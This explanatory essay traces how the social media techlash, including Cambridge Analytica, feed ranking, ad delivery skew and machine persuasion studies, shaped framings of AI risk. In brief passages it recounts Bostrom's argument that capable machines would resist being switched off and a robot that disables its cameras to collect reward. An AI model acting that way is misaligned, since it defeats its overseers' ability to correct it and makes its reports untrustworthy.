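# How the techlash over social media shaped public and expert framings of AI risk

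## What the techlash was, and how AI risk was discussed before it

The techlash was the broad public and political turn against large technology companies, especially Facebook and Google. Most accounts date its start to 2016 or 2017. By 2018 the main grievances were the harvesting of personal data, false news, addictive design and monopoly. Much of the anger was about recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products a user sees, and the systems that decide which advertisements each user sees. Both rely on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from data.

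In the years that followed, AI itself began to alarm the public, and legislators, campaigners and researchers began explaining its dangers by comparing it with social media. The techlash may have shaped how they framed AI risk, meaning which aspects of the issue they selected to define the problem, its cause and its remedy. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as the next Facebook feed will look for the fault in the company's business model, while someone who thinks of it as a forerunner of machines smarter than their makers will look for it in the difficulty of controlling such machines, whoever owns them.

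### The word and its changing complaint

The word "techlash" came into use some years before the events it now names. In *The coming tech-lash*, published in The Economist, Adrian Wooldridge (2013) predicted a "peasants' revolt against the sovereigns of cyberspace" during 2014. His charges were mostly economic and did not concern feeds or targeted advertising. He wrote that Google was worth about six times as much as General Motors but employed around a fifth as many people, that Google and Apple supplied over 90% of smartphone operating systems, and that the companies dodged taxes, hired lobbyists and had passed data to the US National Security Agency. In an interview for IT Business Edge's *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*, Wooldridge said the anger had been slow to arrive because people liked their iPads, whereas bankers had nothing comparable to offer.

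(He was not quite the first to use the word. Garson O'Toole (2019), in *techlash*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list, turned up an example from Advertising Age in 2000, where it meant a dislike of all things digital.)

The revolt did not come in 2014, and when the word took off in 2018, people used it for a different set of complaints. Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) shortlisted "techlash", which lost to "toxic", and defined it as strong and widespread hostility to the growing power of big technology companies, particularly those in Silicon Valley. Oxford focused mainly on data privacy and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the Facebook data of millions of people. It also cited the financier George Soros, who attacked Facebook and Google as a monopolistic menace, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who likened technology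 to tobacco because of its "addictive qualities". The Financial Times also made "techlash" one of its words of the year, according to *Goodbye 2018* (2018) by the British campaign group Doteveryone. American Dialect Society members voted it the digital word of the year, according to the society's *2018 Word of the Year is tender-age shelter* (2019).

At the turn of 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and his co-author Carol Ann Browne wrote in *Today in Technology* that people commonly used "Techlash" for several issues at once. Old complaints about monopoly and wealth continued alongside newer ones about manipulation, discrimination and addiction. The newer complaints bear more directly on AI because they concern what an automated system does to the people it serves.

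### What set it off, and how deep it went

The fullest study of the change is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California who had worked in technology public relations and journalism. In October 2016 she proposed a project on how soft and promotional the technology press was. When she reviewed a full year of coverage from 2017, she found so many scandals and investigations that she changed her subject. For her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), she used a media-monitoring tool to find peaks in coverage across 253,462 news articles and blog posts, analysed 130 company statements, and interviewed 13 journalists and five public relations professionals.

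Weiss-Blatt asked the interviewees which story had formed the techlash. She reported in Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* that all of them named, in one way or another, Trump's election in November 2016. Few thought it was the story they had written about most, but it was the theme underlying the others: BuzzFeed's finding that month that false election stories had outperformed real ones on Facebook, then the revelations about Russian interference, then the appearance of Facebook, Google and Twitter before Congress on November 1, 2017. Weiss-Blatt suggested that the techlash might have been much smaller if Hillary Clinton had won, partly because many people inside the industry would have had no reason to turn on it.

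That is the view of 18 people looking back on their own trade, and nobody can test it by rerunning the election. Weiss-Blatt's larger dataset also points to more causes than her interviewees named. The Equifax data breach, the WannaCry cyberattack, false news after the Las Vegas shooting, and Susan Fowler's account of sexual harassment at Uber all came in the same year. The companies had grown very large, and they answered each scandal in much the same way, by saying that bad actors had misused a good product. Weiss-Blatt also called the thinking behind the coverage deterministic, because journalists wrote as if technology pushed society in bad directions by itself, with little role for human choice or social context. Readers who had picked up this way of thinking from stories about Facebook could easily apply it to AI.

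Leonid Bershidsky, a Bloomberg writer, doubted that the public had turned against technology companies. In a 2021 column carried by the Taipei Times, he counted negative news about Facebook on an average of 255 days a year from 2018 to 2020, the most for any company in the S&P 500. Yet since the start of 2018, Facebook's market value had doubled and Google's had grown 2.6 times, while the index had risen 69%. Facebook reported 1.9 billion daily users, 460 million more than in early 2018. Trust in technology companies had fallen from 76% in 2017 to 68% in the Edelman survey he cited, but he gave more weight to people's behavior than to their survey answers and concluded that the techlash was "a niche phenomenon".

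Bershidsky's figures are hard to dispute, and Weiss-Blatt also recorded that usage and profits kept growing, but the figures support a weaker conclusion than he drew. People stay on a service they distrust when their friends are there, and Bershidsky himself granted that officials and politicians respond to sustained bad press whether or not ordinary users do. The people who write laws, fund research and report on AI are also a small group. A techlash mainly among journalists, officials and disillusioned engineers could change how that group thought about the next technology without affecting share prices.

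### How a feed ranks posts

Most of the later arguments depend on what a feed does, which Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company wants its users to be content, to come back and to look at advertisements, but no one can measure how showing one post at one moment affects any of that. The company can measure engagement, meaning whether the user clicked, liked, commented, shared or kept watching. Engineers therefore train the system to increase engagement as a proxy for the company's real goals, a practice called engagement optimisation.

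Researchers who compared five platforms for the Knight First Amendment Institute found that all five build their feeds in the same three steps. The software first collects candidate posts, from accounts the user follows or from strangers, and then scores each one. Finally, it arranges the posts roughly in order of score, with adjustments so that one author does not fill the screen, and inserts advertisements.

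The scoring stage matters most. For each candidate the system in effect asks how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post, and turns the answer into probabilities. Facebook's formula from 2018, as Narayanan pieced it together from company statements and leaked documents, looked approximately like this:

*score = affinity × [w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …]*

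Here each P is the predicted probability that the user will take the action in brackets, each w is a weight that Facebook's staff set by hand, and affinity measures how close the user is to the person posting. In 2018 a reshare carried 30 times the weight of a like. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare, and another has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare. If affinity is equal and a like has a weight of 1, the first post scores 0.30 and the second 0.40, so the second ranks higher even though the user is much less likely to like it. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5, which would lower the second post's score to 0.115, well below the first's.

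In 2018 Facebook said it aimed to show people more from friends and family. By 2019 its own staff had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, though nobody had programmed the software to favour such posts. Narayanan thinks the 2020 correction may also have backfired, because it left a high weight on comments, which divisive posts attract. He says only further internal documents could confirm this.

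These systems also predict any one person's behavior poorly, which many critics overlooked. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the software recommends; on TikTok the figure is a little over 5%. The predictions are useful only across millions of people, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that an algorithm can read or steer an individual mind.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that when X, formerly Twitter, published its code in January 2026, the feed still ranked posts by predicted engagement, now using a model derived from the chatbot Grok. X withheld the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the sum above for the new feed.

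### How an advertisement reaches a user

Advertising uses a related prediction, combined with what advertisers offer to pay. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the process on Facebook into two phases. In the first, the advertiser supplies text and images, chooses an audience (known as ad targeting) and sets a bid or budget. At the time, advertisers could target people by more than 1,000 defined attributes and hundreds of thousands of looser ones. They could also upload names and addresses to reach those people, or ask Facebook to find others who resembled them.

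In the second phase, ad delivery, the platform decides which of the targeted people will see the advertisement. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Facebook holds an automatic auction among all the advertisements whose audience includes that person. It combines each bid with an estimate of how likely the advertisement is to get the result the advertiser wants and a judgement of the advertisement's quality and relevance, so the highest bid does not always win. Meta's *Bidding overview* calls the result of such a calculation an effective bid. Leaving quality aside, a $2 bid for a click that Facebook considers 1% likely is worth two cents, so it loses to a $1 bid for a click that is 3% likely, which is worth three cents.

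An advertiser can therefore target every adult in a city but reach a much narrower group, because the platform predicts who will click and some people cost more to reach than others. In public debate, critics often confused the two phases, blaming advertisers' choices for results that came from the platform's predictions, or the reverse.

### Two communities before the techlash

In AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, Narayanan describes recommendation algorithms as probably the type of AI that most shapes people's experience online. In 2016, the people who worried about AI in general belonged roughly to two communities with different concerns, and few of them were thinking mainly about social media feeds. Both communities were already active before the election.

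The first became known as AI safety, and its main concern was loss of control over machines much more capable than people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the standard statement of the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine need not have humane goals. Almost any goal would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. If its makers specified the goal even slightly wrongly, greater ability would make the result worse. His best-known illustration is a machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and converts everything within reach into them.

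In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. Others in the field were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Besides superintelligence, the research agenda that accompanied the letter listed unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy.

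*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, treated AI risk as an ordinary engineering problem. Its running example was a cleaning robot that may simply shut off its cameras if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. This is the same kind of failure as a social media feed that maximizes clicks at its users' expense, and the paper appeared several months before the techlash began.

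The second community studied harm from systems already in use, and its members later became the core of AI ethics. Ali and colleagues recount that it formed as algorithms spread through daily life. Its members usually had no access to the software itself, so they varied the inputs and compared the outputs. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard reported that Google searches brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often for names more common among Black Americans than for names more common among white Americans. A series of academic workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning started in 2014. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues used simulated web users to show that Google displayed advertisements for high-paid executive jobs more often to profiles marked male. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that software used in US courts to predict reoffending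 wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants.

Two of those four examples concern online advertising, so researchers were already studying the systems that the techlash would make notorious. Some of what looks like the techlash's influence on AI ethics may instead have been researchers' influence on journalists.

### What would count as influence

Since both communities existed before the techlash, a claim that it "shaped" the debate on AI needs evidence for each particular idea, organisation or law. Documentary evidence is best. Legislators may name social media as their reason for an AI bill, campaigners may bring staff and donors from one cause to the other, or an AI statute may repeat a clause from platform law. Each of these is strong evidence of a connection, but they show slightly different things. Copied wording shows where drafters got their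 text, but not whether they would have written a different rule without it. A politician who invokes Facebook may be using a familiar example to support something he already wanted.

The timing of public concern about AI is only weak evidence that the techlash shaped it. Much of that concern came after the techlash, but it also came after rapid progress in machine learning and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave anyone with a browser access to a capable chatbot. Legislatures would probably have taken an interest in that even if Cambridge Analytica had never existed. Assessing the techlash's influence requires comparing what happened with what people would have thought or done about AI without it, which is a matter of judgement.

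Bostrom's argument, the open letter and Sweeney's study of advertisements all appeared before November 2016, so later scandals cannot have prompted them. Those scandals could still have brought these works a larger audience, or made that audience less willing to believe companies that said their systems were safe.

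## Cambridge Analytica and the fear of machine persuasion

Cambridge Analytica became the best-known scandal of the techlash and spread the idea that software could work out people's characters from their clicks and use that knowledge to change their votes. Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner who investigated the firm, recalled in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* (2020) that the use of personal data had become "a dinner table topic", with a television drama and a Netflix documentary. Data was misused on an enormous scale. There is much less evidence that the firm could persuade anyone, but that part of the story had the most influence on how people thought about AI.

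### How the firm got its data

Denham's staff at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began investigating the use of data in political advertising in May 2017, according to Decision Marketing's *UK data giants 'off the hook' over Cambridge Analytica*. They examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and the ICO (2020) reported its conclusions in a letter to Parliament.

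The story began when Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook personality quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used it and let it read their Facebook data. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app read data about those users' friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. By Facebook's estimate, the app collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan compared users' quiz answers with the pages they had "liked", and used the pattern to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.

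In April 2014 Facebook restricted the data apps could collect about users' friends, but gave existing apps a grace period. Kogan asked for longer access, saying it was for research. Facebook refused but left the app running, and in June 2014 his company signed a contract to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL Elections, which traded mainly as Cambridge Analytica. Kogan's company eventually shared data on about 30 million registered American voters. SCL matched them by name, date of birth and location to the voter rolls and consumer records it already held. It then used machine learning to score each person for partisanship and other traits, and grouped similar people into audiences for political advertisements.

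In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the firm closed within weeks. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Facebook £500,000. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine against Facebook in July 2019. SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO notice, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years. In 2017 Nix had signed a certificate assuring Facebook that SCL had destroyed all the data, but the ICO found that SCL's own staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

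### What the firm could do with it

SCL claimed in its marketing to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans," which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The files the ICO found included about 500 items of consumer data on each of 160 million people, 3,000 items on each of 100 million, and Facebook likes for 30 million. The firm's methods were ordinary. Its analysts tried the standard algorithms in free software libraries and kept whichever predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO expected them to be much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

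The ICO also concluded that the firm was not involved in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on the UK Independence Party's membership data. The data Kogan shared with the firm covered American voters, so it could not have helped in the referendum. The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not tell which data was used in which campaign.

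Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that newspapers had misreported the letter as clearing everyone, when Denham had only answered a committee's questions. Her evidence was also incomplete, because several senior figures refused interviews and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. The US Senate Intelligence Committee complained that it could not get the firm's communications because the British authorities had seized them, although Denham told the UK Parliament that the senators had never asked her for the evidence. Nobody outside the firm has a full list of the advertisements it placed or the people who saw them. Still, if the firm had a secret method, the ICO's search of its computers would have been a good chance to find it, and the ICO found instead that the firm used free software and had sceptical employees.

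### Do personality-matched advertisements work?

The best evidence for the firm's sales pitch came from researchers unconnected with its campaigns. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that the researchers ran on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by likes that were associated with personality traits. For instance, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" extraverts.

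Researchers wrote some advertisements for a British beauty retailer to appeal to introverts and others to appeal to extraverts, then showed each kind to both groups. The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with 10 for mismatched advertisements. Matching made no difference to clicks.

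A campaign for a crossword app matched advertisements to people's openness to new experience. It reached 84,176 people, and those who saw the matching version were 1.38 times as likely as the others to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. Nearly all the difference in installations came from people low in openness. The researchers also advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were mostly introverted. When they replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" with a gentler message about winding down after a hard day, installations per person reached rose by about 15%.

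Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) replied in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that this design could not show cause and effect, because other differences between the groups might explain the results. For example, Facebook's ad delivery software may have found likelier buyers within each audience for some advertisements than for others.

Even if the figures are right, the effect involves very few people. A gain of five purchases per 100,000, applied to the 30 million voters in Kogan's data, comes to about 1,500 purchases. Buying make-up is also a much smaller commitment than changing sides in a presidential election.

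Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran an experiment on political persuasion in 2022, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income to over 23,000 survey participants, and used the responses to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. The model then chose advertisements for some of another 5,000 people. Choosing by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using two, three or four characteristics brought no further gain. The advantage also varied a lot between the two policies.

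David Rand, one of the researchers, said that targeting was worthwhile but "clearly not mind control". He also pointed out that a company learns at once whether a customer has bought something and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign seldom finds out how anyone voted. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded from a field experiment that even large digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections probably have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out.

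Some results are less reassuring. Almog Simchon and colleagues found in 2024 that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive, and that AI could produce them automatically. Bernard (2024) took this as a reason for concern in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used a language model to score how much political messages that had run on Facebook in the UK would appeal to people high in openness. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

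These experiments suggest that tailoring a message often helps a little, which could matter in a very close election. But most of the benefit seems to come from tailoring to party or some other broad trait, and campaigns knew their voters' parties long before Facebook existed. The detailed psychological profiles that Cambridge Analytica claimed to offer seem to add little.

### Persuasion by chatbot

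Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, removed one practical obstacle to the firm's idea by letting a campaign have a different message written for every voter at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages, some of them tailored to what readers had disclosed about themselves. Both kinds of message were persuasive, but the study found no benefit from tailoring. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be chance.

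A much larger study appeared in Science the following year. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 British adults converse with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared them with people who had not been through a persuasive conversation. Because they varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the user, they could estimate how much each of these contributed:

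| What the researchers varied | Extra change in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation to the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
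| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.50 |

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text. The rows have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but personalisation clearly had the smallest effect. To test it, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the user's opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with users' age, gender, party and other details, and used such details to select replies. None of these three methods added as much as one point. The details were demographic and political, so this was not a direct test of personality matching, but the models had far better data and were far more capable than anything the ICO found on SCL's servers.

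Models were more persuasive when they gave more information, gaining about 0.3 points for each checkable claim. But pushing a model to use facts could make its claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not themselves seem to help, since a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

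These are large effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a separate study in Nature, in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. There is also some evidence that the changes last, with between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remaining a month later.

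All these people were taking part in studies, however. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many voters would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a machine, and call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Still, the fear of machine persuasion has much better support now than it had in 2018. The danger is different from the one Cambridge Analytica advertised, which depended on profiling voters, because a machine that can argue with anyone at length and produce claim after claim needs little information about the person it is arguing with.

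### Manipulation on the list of AI risks

Most of this research came too late to affect how governments first thought about manipulation. The UK had set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise it on AI and other uses of data. In the October 2018 Budget, seven months after Wylie's account, the Chancellor announced that the CDEI would study how data shaped people's experiences online. The CDEI held two days of discussions with 147 members of the public and surveyed about 2,200 more. Its first formal recommendations to the government, in February 2020, were about social media feeds and advertisements.

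In *Online targeting* (2020), the CDEI treated feeds and targeted advertisements as AI systems and concluded that the big platforms fell short of the AI principles that 42 countries had adopted through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The possible harms it listed included manipulating people's behaviour and beliefs and exploiting their impulses and vulnerabilities. It recommended a regulator with a code of practice, access to platforms' data for independent researchers, and public archives of political advertisements, but did not propose restricting targeting. In its survey, 61% of people favoured having an independent body regulate targeting, and 17% preferred to leave it to the companies.

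The CDEI admitted that there was little evidence beyond anecdote, and added that "absence of evidence of harm is not evidence of absence of harm". It reported the evidence it did have less carefully, writing that people were 40% more likely to click on personality-matched advertisements and 50% more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues had written "up to" before both figures. The 40% increase in clicks came from the crossword app campaign, and the 50% increase in purchases came from the beauty campaign, where matching had no effect on clicks.

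The review is good evidence that the techlash influenced AI policy, since AI advisers devoted their first major inquiry to the techlash's complaints. It is weaker evidence that Cambridge Analytica in particular had an influence, because the Chancellor's brief covered online experiences in general and the CDEI gave as much attention to addictive design, extremism and discrimination as to elections. Manipulation has remained a recognized AI risk ever since, and the European Union later banned some manipulative uses of AI.

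### Disinformation written by machines

Some people also feared that AI would write the lies as well as find the right voters for them. In February 2018, a month before Wylie's account appeared, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) warned that AI could make targeted propaganda and faked videos cheaper and more convincing. One of its scenarios was an automated disinformation campaign that sent personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Its 26 authors came from both sides of the later debate on AI. Some worked on long-term risk at Oxford and Cambridge, and others worked at OpenAI or at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The revelations of March 2018 cannot have prompted their warning, but the public was already worried about propaganda on social media. Facebook, Google and Twitter had answered to Congress over Russian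 interference about three months before the paper was published.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI researchers should sometimes think about misuse before publishing their work. OpenAI tried this a year later with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the company had held back the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. The worries about fake news and abusive posts came directly from the complaints against Facebook and Twitter.

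OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest, with 124 million, came out in February 2019. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay was meant to give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Over those months OpenAI and its outside partners looked for abuse and found "minimal evidence of misuse".

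Many AI researchers disliked the policy, complaining that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and getting publicity from it, and that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. Others could also build their own. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model the same size as the version OpenAI was still withholding. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that when Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, the model leaked after 12 days. Staged release nevertheless remained a recommended practice.

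The lack of misuse did not settle the argument, because OpenAI could see it as a sign that caution had done little harm, and its critics could see it as a sign that there had been nothing to fear. GPT-2 was also a poor test, because its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could hire people who wrote better.

### The forecasts and the elections

Far better models were available to anyone by 2024, when countries with more than half the world's population held national elections. A fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote had already circulated shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

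There was far less AI-generated deception in elections than many people had expected. In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute of 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine Wired had collected. They reported that half involved no attempt to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated content had changed the result of the British or the American election, but cautioned that such effects are hard to measure.

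The most recent evidence is more mixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 8, 2026) described one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a bogus research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, had written much of the centre's material themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly wanted ChatGPT's help with reports to their superiors.

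The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, which is close to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the comments.

The Russian campaign had some success. A few of its stories spread far enough for officials to deny them, and OpenAI placed it in Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. But its methods were mostly old: a front organisation, forged papers and unwitting helpers. Some of the evidence for its reach comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and the operators had as much reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica's salesmen did. OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models, so it cannot detect a propagandist who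 downloads a model and runs it privately.

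## Discrimination in Facebook's housing and job advertisements

Critics of Cambridge Analytica worried about the messages that targeting brought to voters. The same tools could also keep people from seeing advertisements, and civil rights groups were especially concerned about those for homes, jobs and loans. US law had long banned discrimination in such advertisements, so these groups could sue Facebook without waiting for new legislation. The dispute eventually led to court-supervised changes to Facebook's advertising algorithm.

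### Excluding users by "ethnic affinity"

In October 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a house. They used Facebook's menus to exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. According to their article, *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, Facebook approved the order in 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, religion, sex or several other characteristics. A civil rights lawyer who saw the menu called it "massively illegal".

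ProPublica's reporters had placed the advertisement in Facebook's housing categories, but it was not for a home. Their test therefore showed what Facebook would allow, but did not show how many landlords were excluding users this way. Facebook replied that ethnic affinity was not race, since it inferred the category from the pages and posts a user had liked, and that its policies banned discrimination. It also said the option had innocent uses, such as leaving Hispanic users out of an English campaign to compare its performance with a Spanish one's. ProPublica contrasted this with the New York Times, which had screened its housing advertisements since losing a lawsuit in 1989 and used software that flagged even phrases like "near churches" for a person to check.

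Two weeks later, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from filtering housing, job and credit advertisements by ethnicity, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). But when ProPublica tried again a year later, it found that Facebook had barely changed its practices, as *Facebook continues to let advertisers racially discriminate in housing ads* (Statt, 2017) reported. Facebook had long maintained that advertisers were responsible for obeying civil rights law. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) described Facebook's fixes as piecemeal.

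The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other groups sued Facebook, which reached a settlement in March 2019. The ACLU (2019), a civil liberties group that was one of the parties, called it a sweeping civil rights settlement. Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target users by age, gender, ZIP code or other attributes that appeared to relate to legally protected groups.

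That settlement dealt mainly with ad targeting. The following week, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discriminating in ad delivery as well (HUD, 2019). HUD alleged that Facebook's machine learning grouped users by their likely response to an ad, and that this could recreate racial and other protected groupings even when the advertiser wanted to reach everybody. ProPublica quoted Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who worked on several of the settled cases, as saying that his side had been making the same argument for nearly a year in an age discrimination case. Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated.

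### Neutral targeting, skewed audiences

Evidence appeared six days after the charge. Ali and colleagues had spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements to test whether delivery alone could skew an advertisement's audience. In their main comparisons, they ran the advertisements at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content and the linked page. Every advertisement therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers, and none targeted people by race or gender.

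Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people they had reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina voter records, which list race, they uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook reported where it had shown each advertisement, so they could infer a viewer's race from the region. For the housing advertisements, the researchers repeated the test with the regions reversed, in case people in Charlotte and Raleigh had different tastes.

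The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Audiences for housing advertisements varied less, from about 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the type and price of the property.

Some of the skew in delivery comes from prices. When the researchers ran one advertisement with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest, because advertisers pay more to reach women and those with small budgets lose the auctions for space on women's feeds. The choice of picture had a larger effect. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female, and the pictures accounted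 for most of the difference.

To check whether Facebook was learning from who clicked, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost completely transparent, so that users saw a white square while the software could still read the image data. The ads targeted all US adults, but the audience was still about 60% men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for the invisible feminine ones. Users could hardly have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

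Ali and colleagues ran these advertisements themselves, set them to attract clicks, and did not claim that lumber companies' real advertisements reach the same audiences. They used the word "skew" and left it to lawyers to decide which skews were discrimination. For example, it might be illegal to show job advertisements mostly to men, but it is probably legal to show cosmetics advertisements mostly to women.

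### How a small difference becomes a large one

A prediction can be accurate, and the difference between two groups slight, and the result may still be very lopsided. Suppose an employer will pay $1 for each click, and Facebook correctly predicts that 2.2% of men and 2.0% of women would click. Leaving aside the quality of the advertisement, showing it is worth 2.2 cents for a man and 2.0 cents for a woman. Suppose also that the best rival offer for each space is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.9 and 2.3 cents. The job advertisement then wins 75% of the auctions for men but only 25% of those for women:

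*men: (2.2 − 1.9) ÷ (2.3 − 1.9) = 75%*

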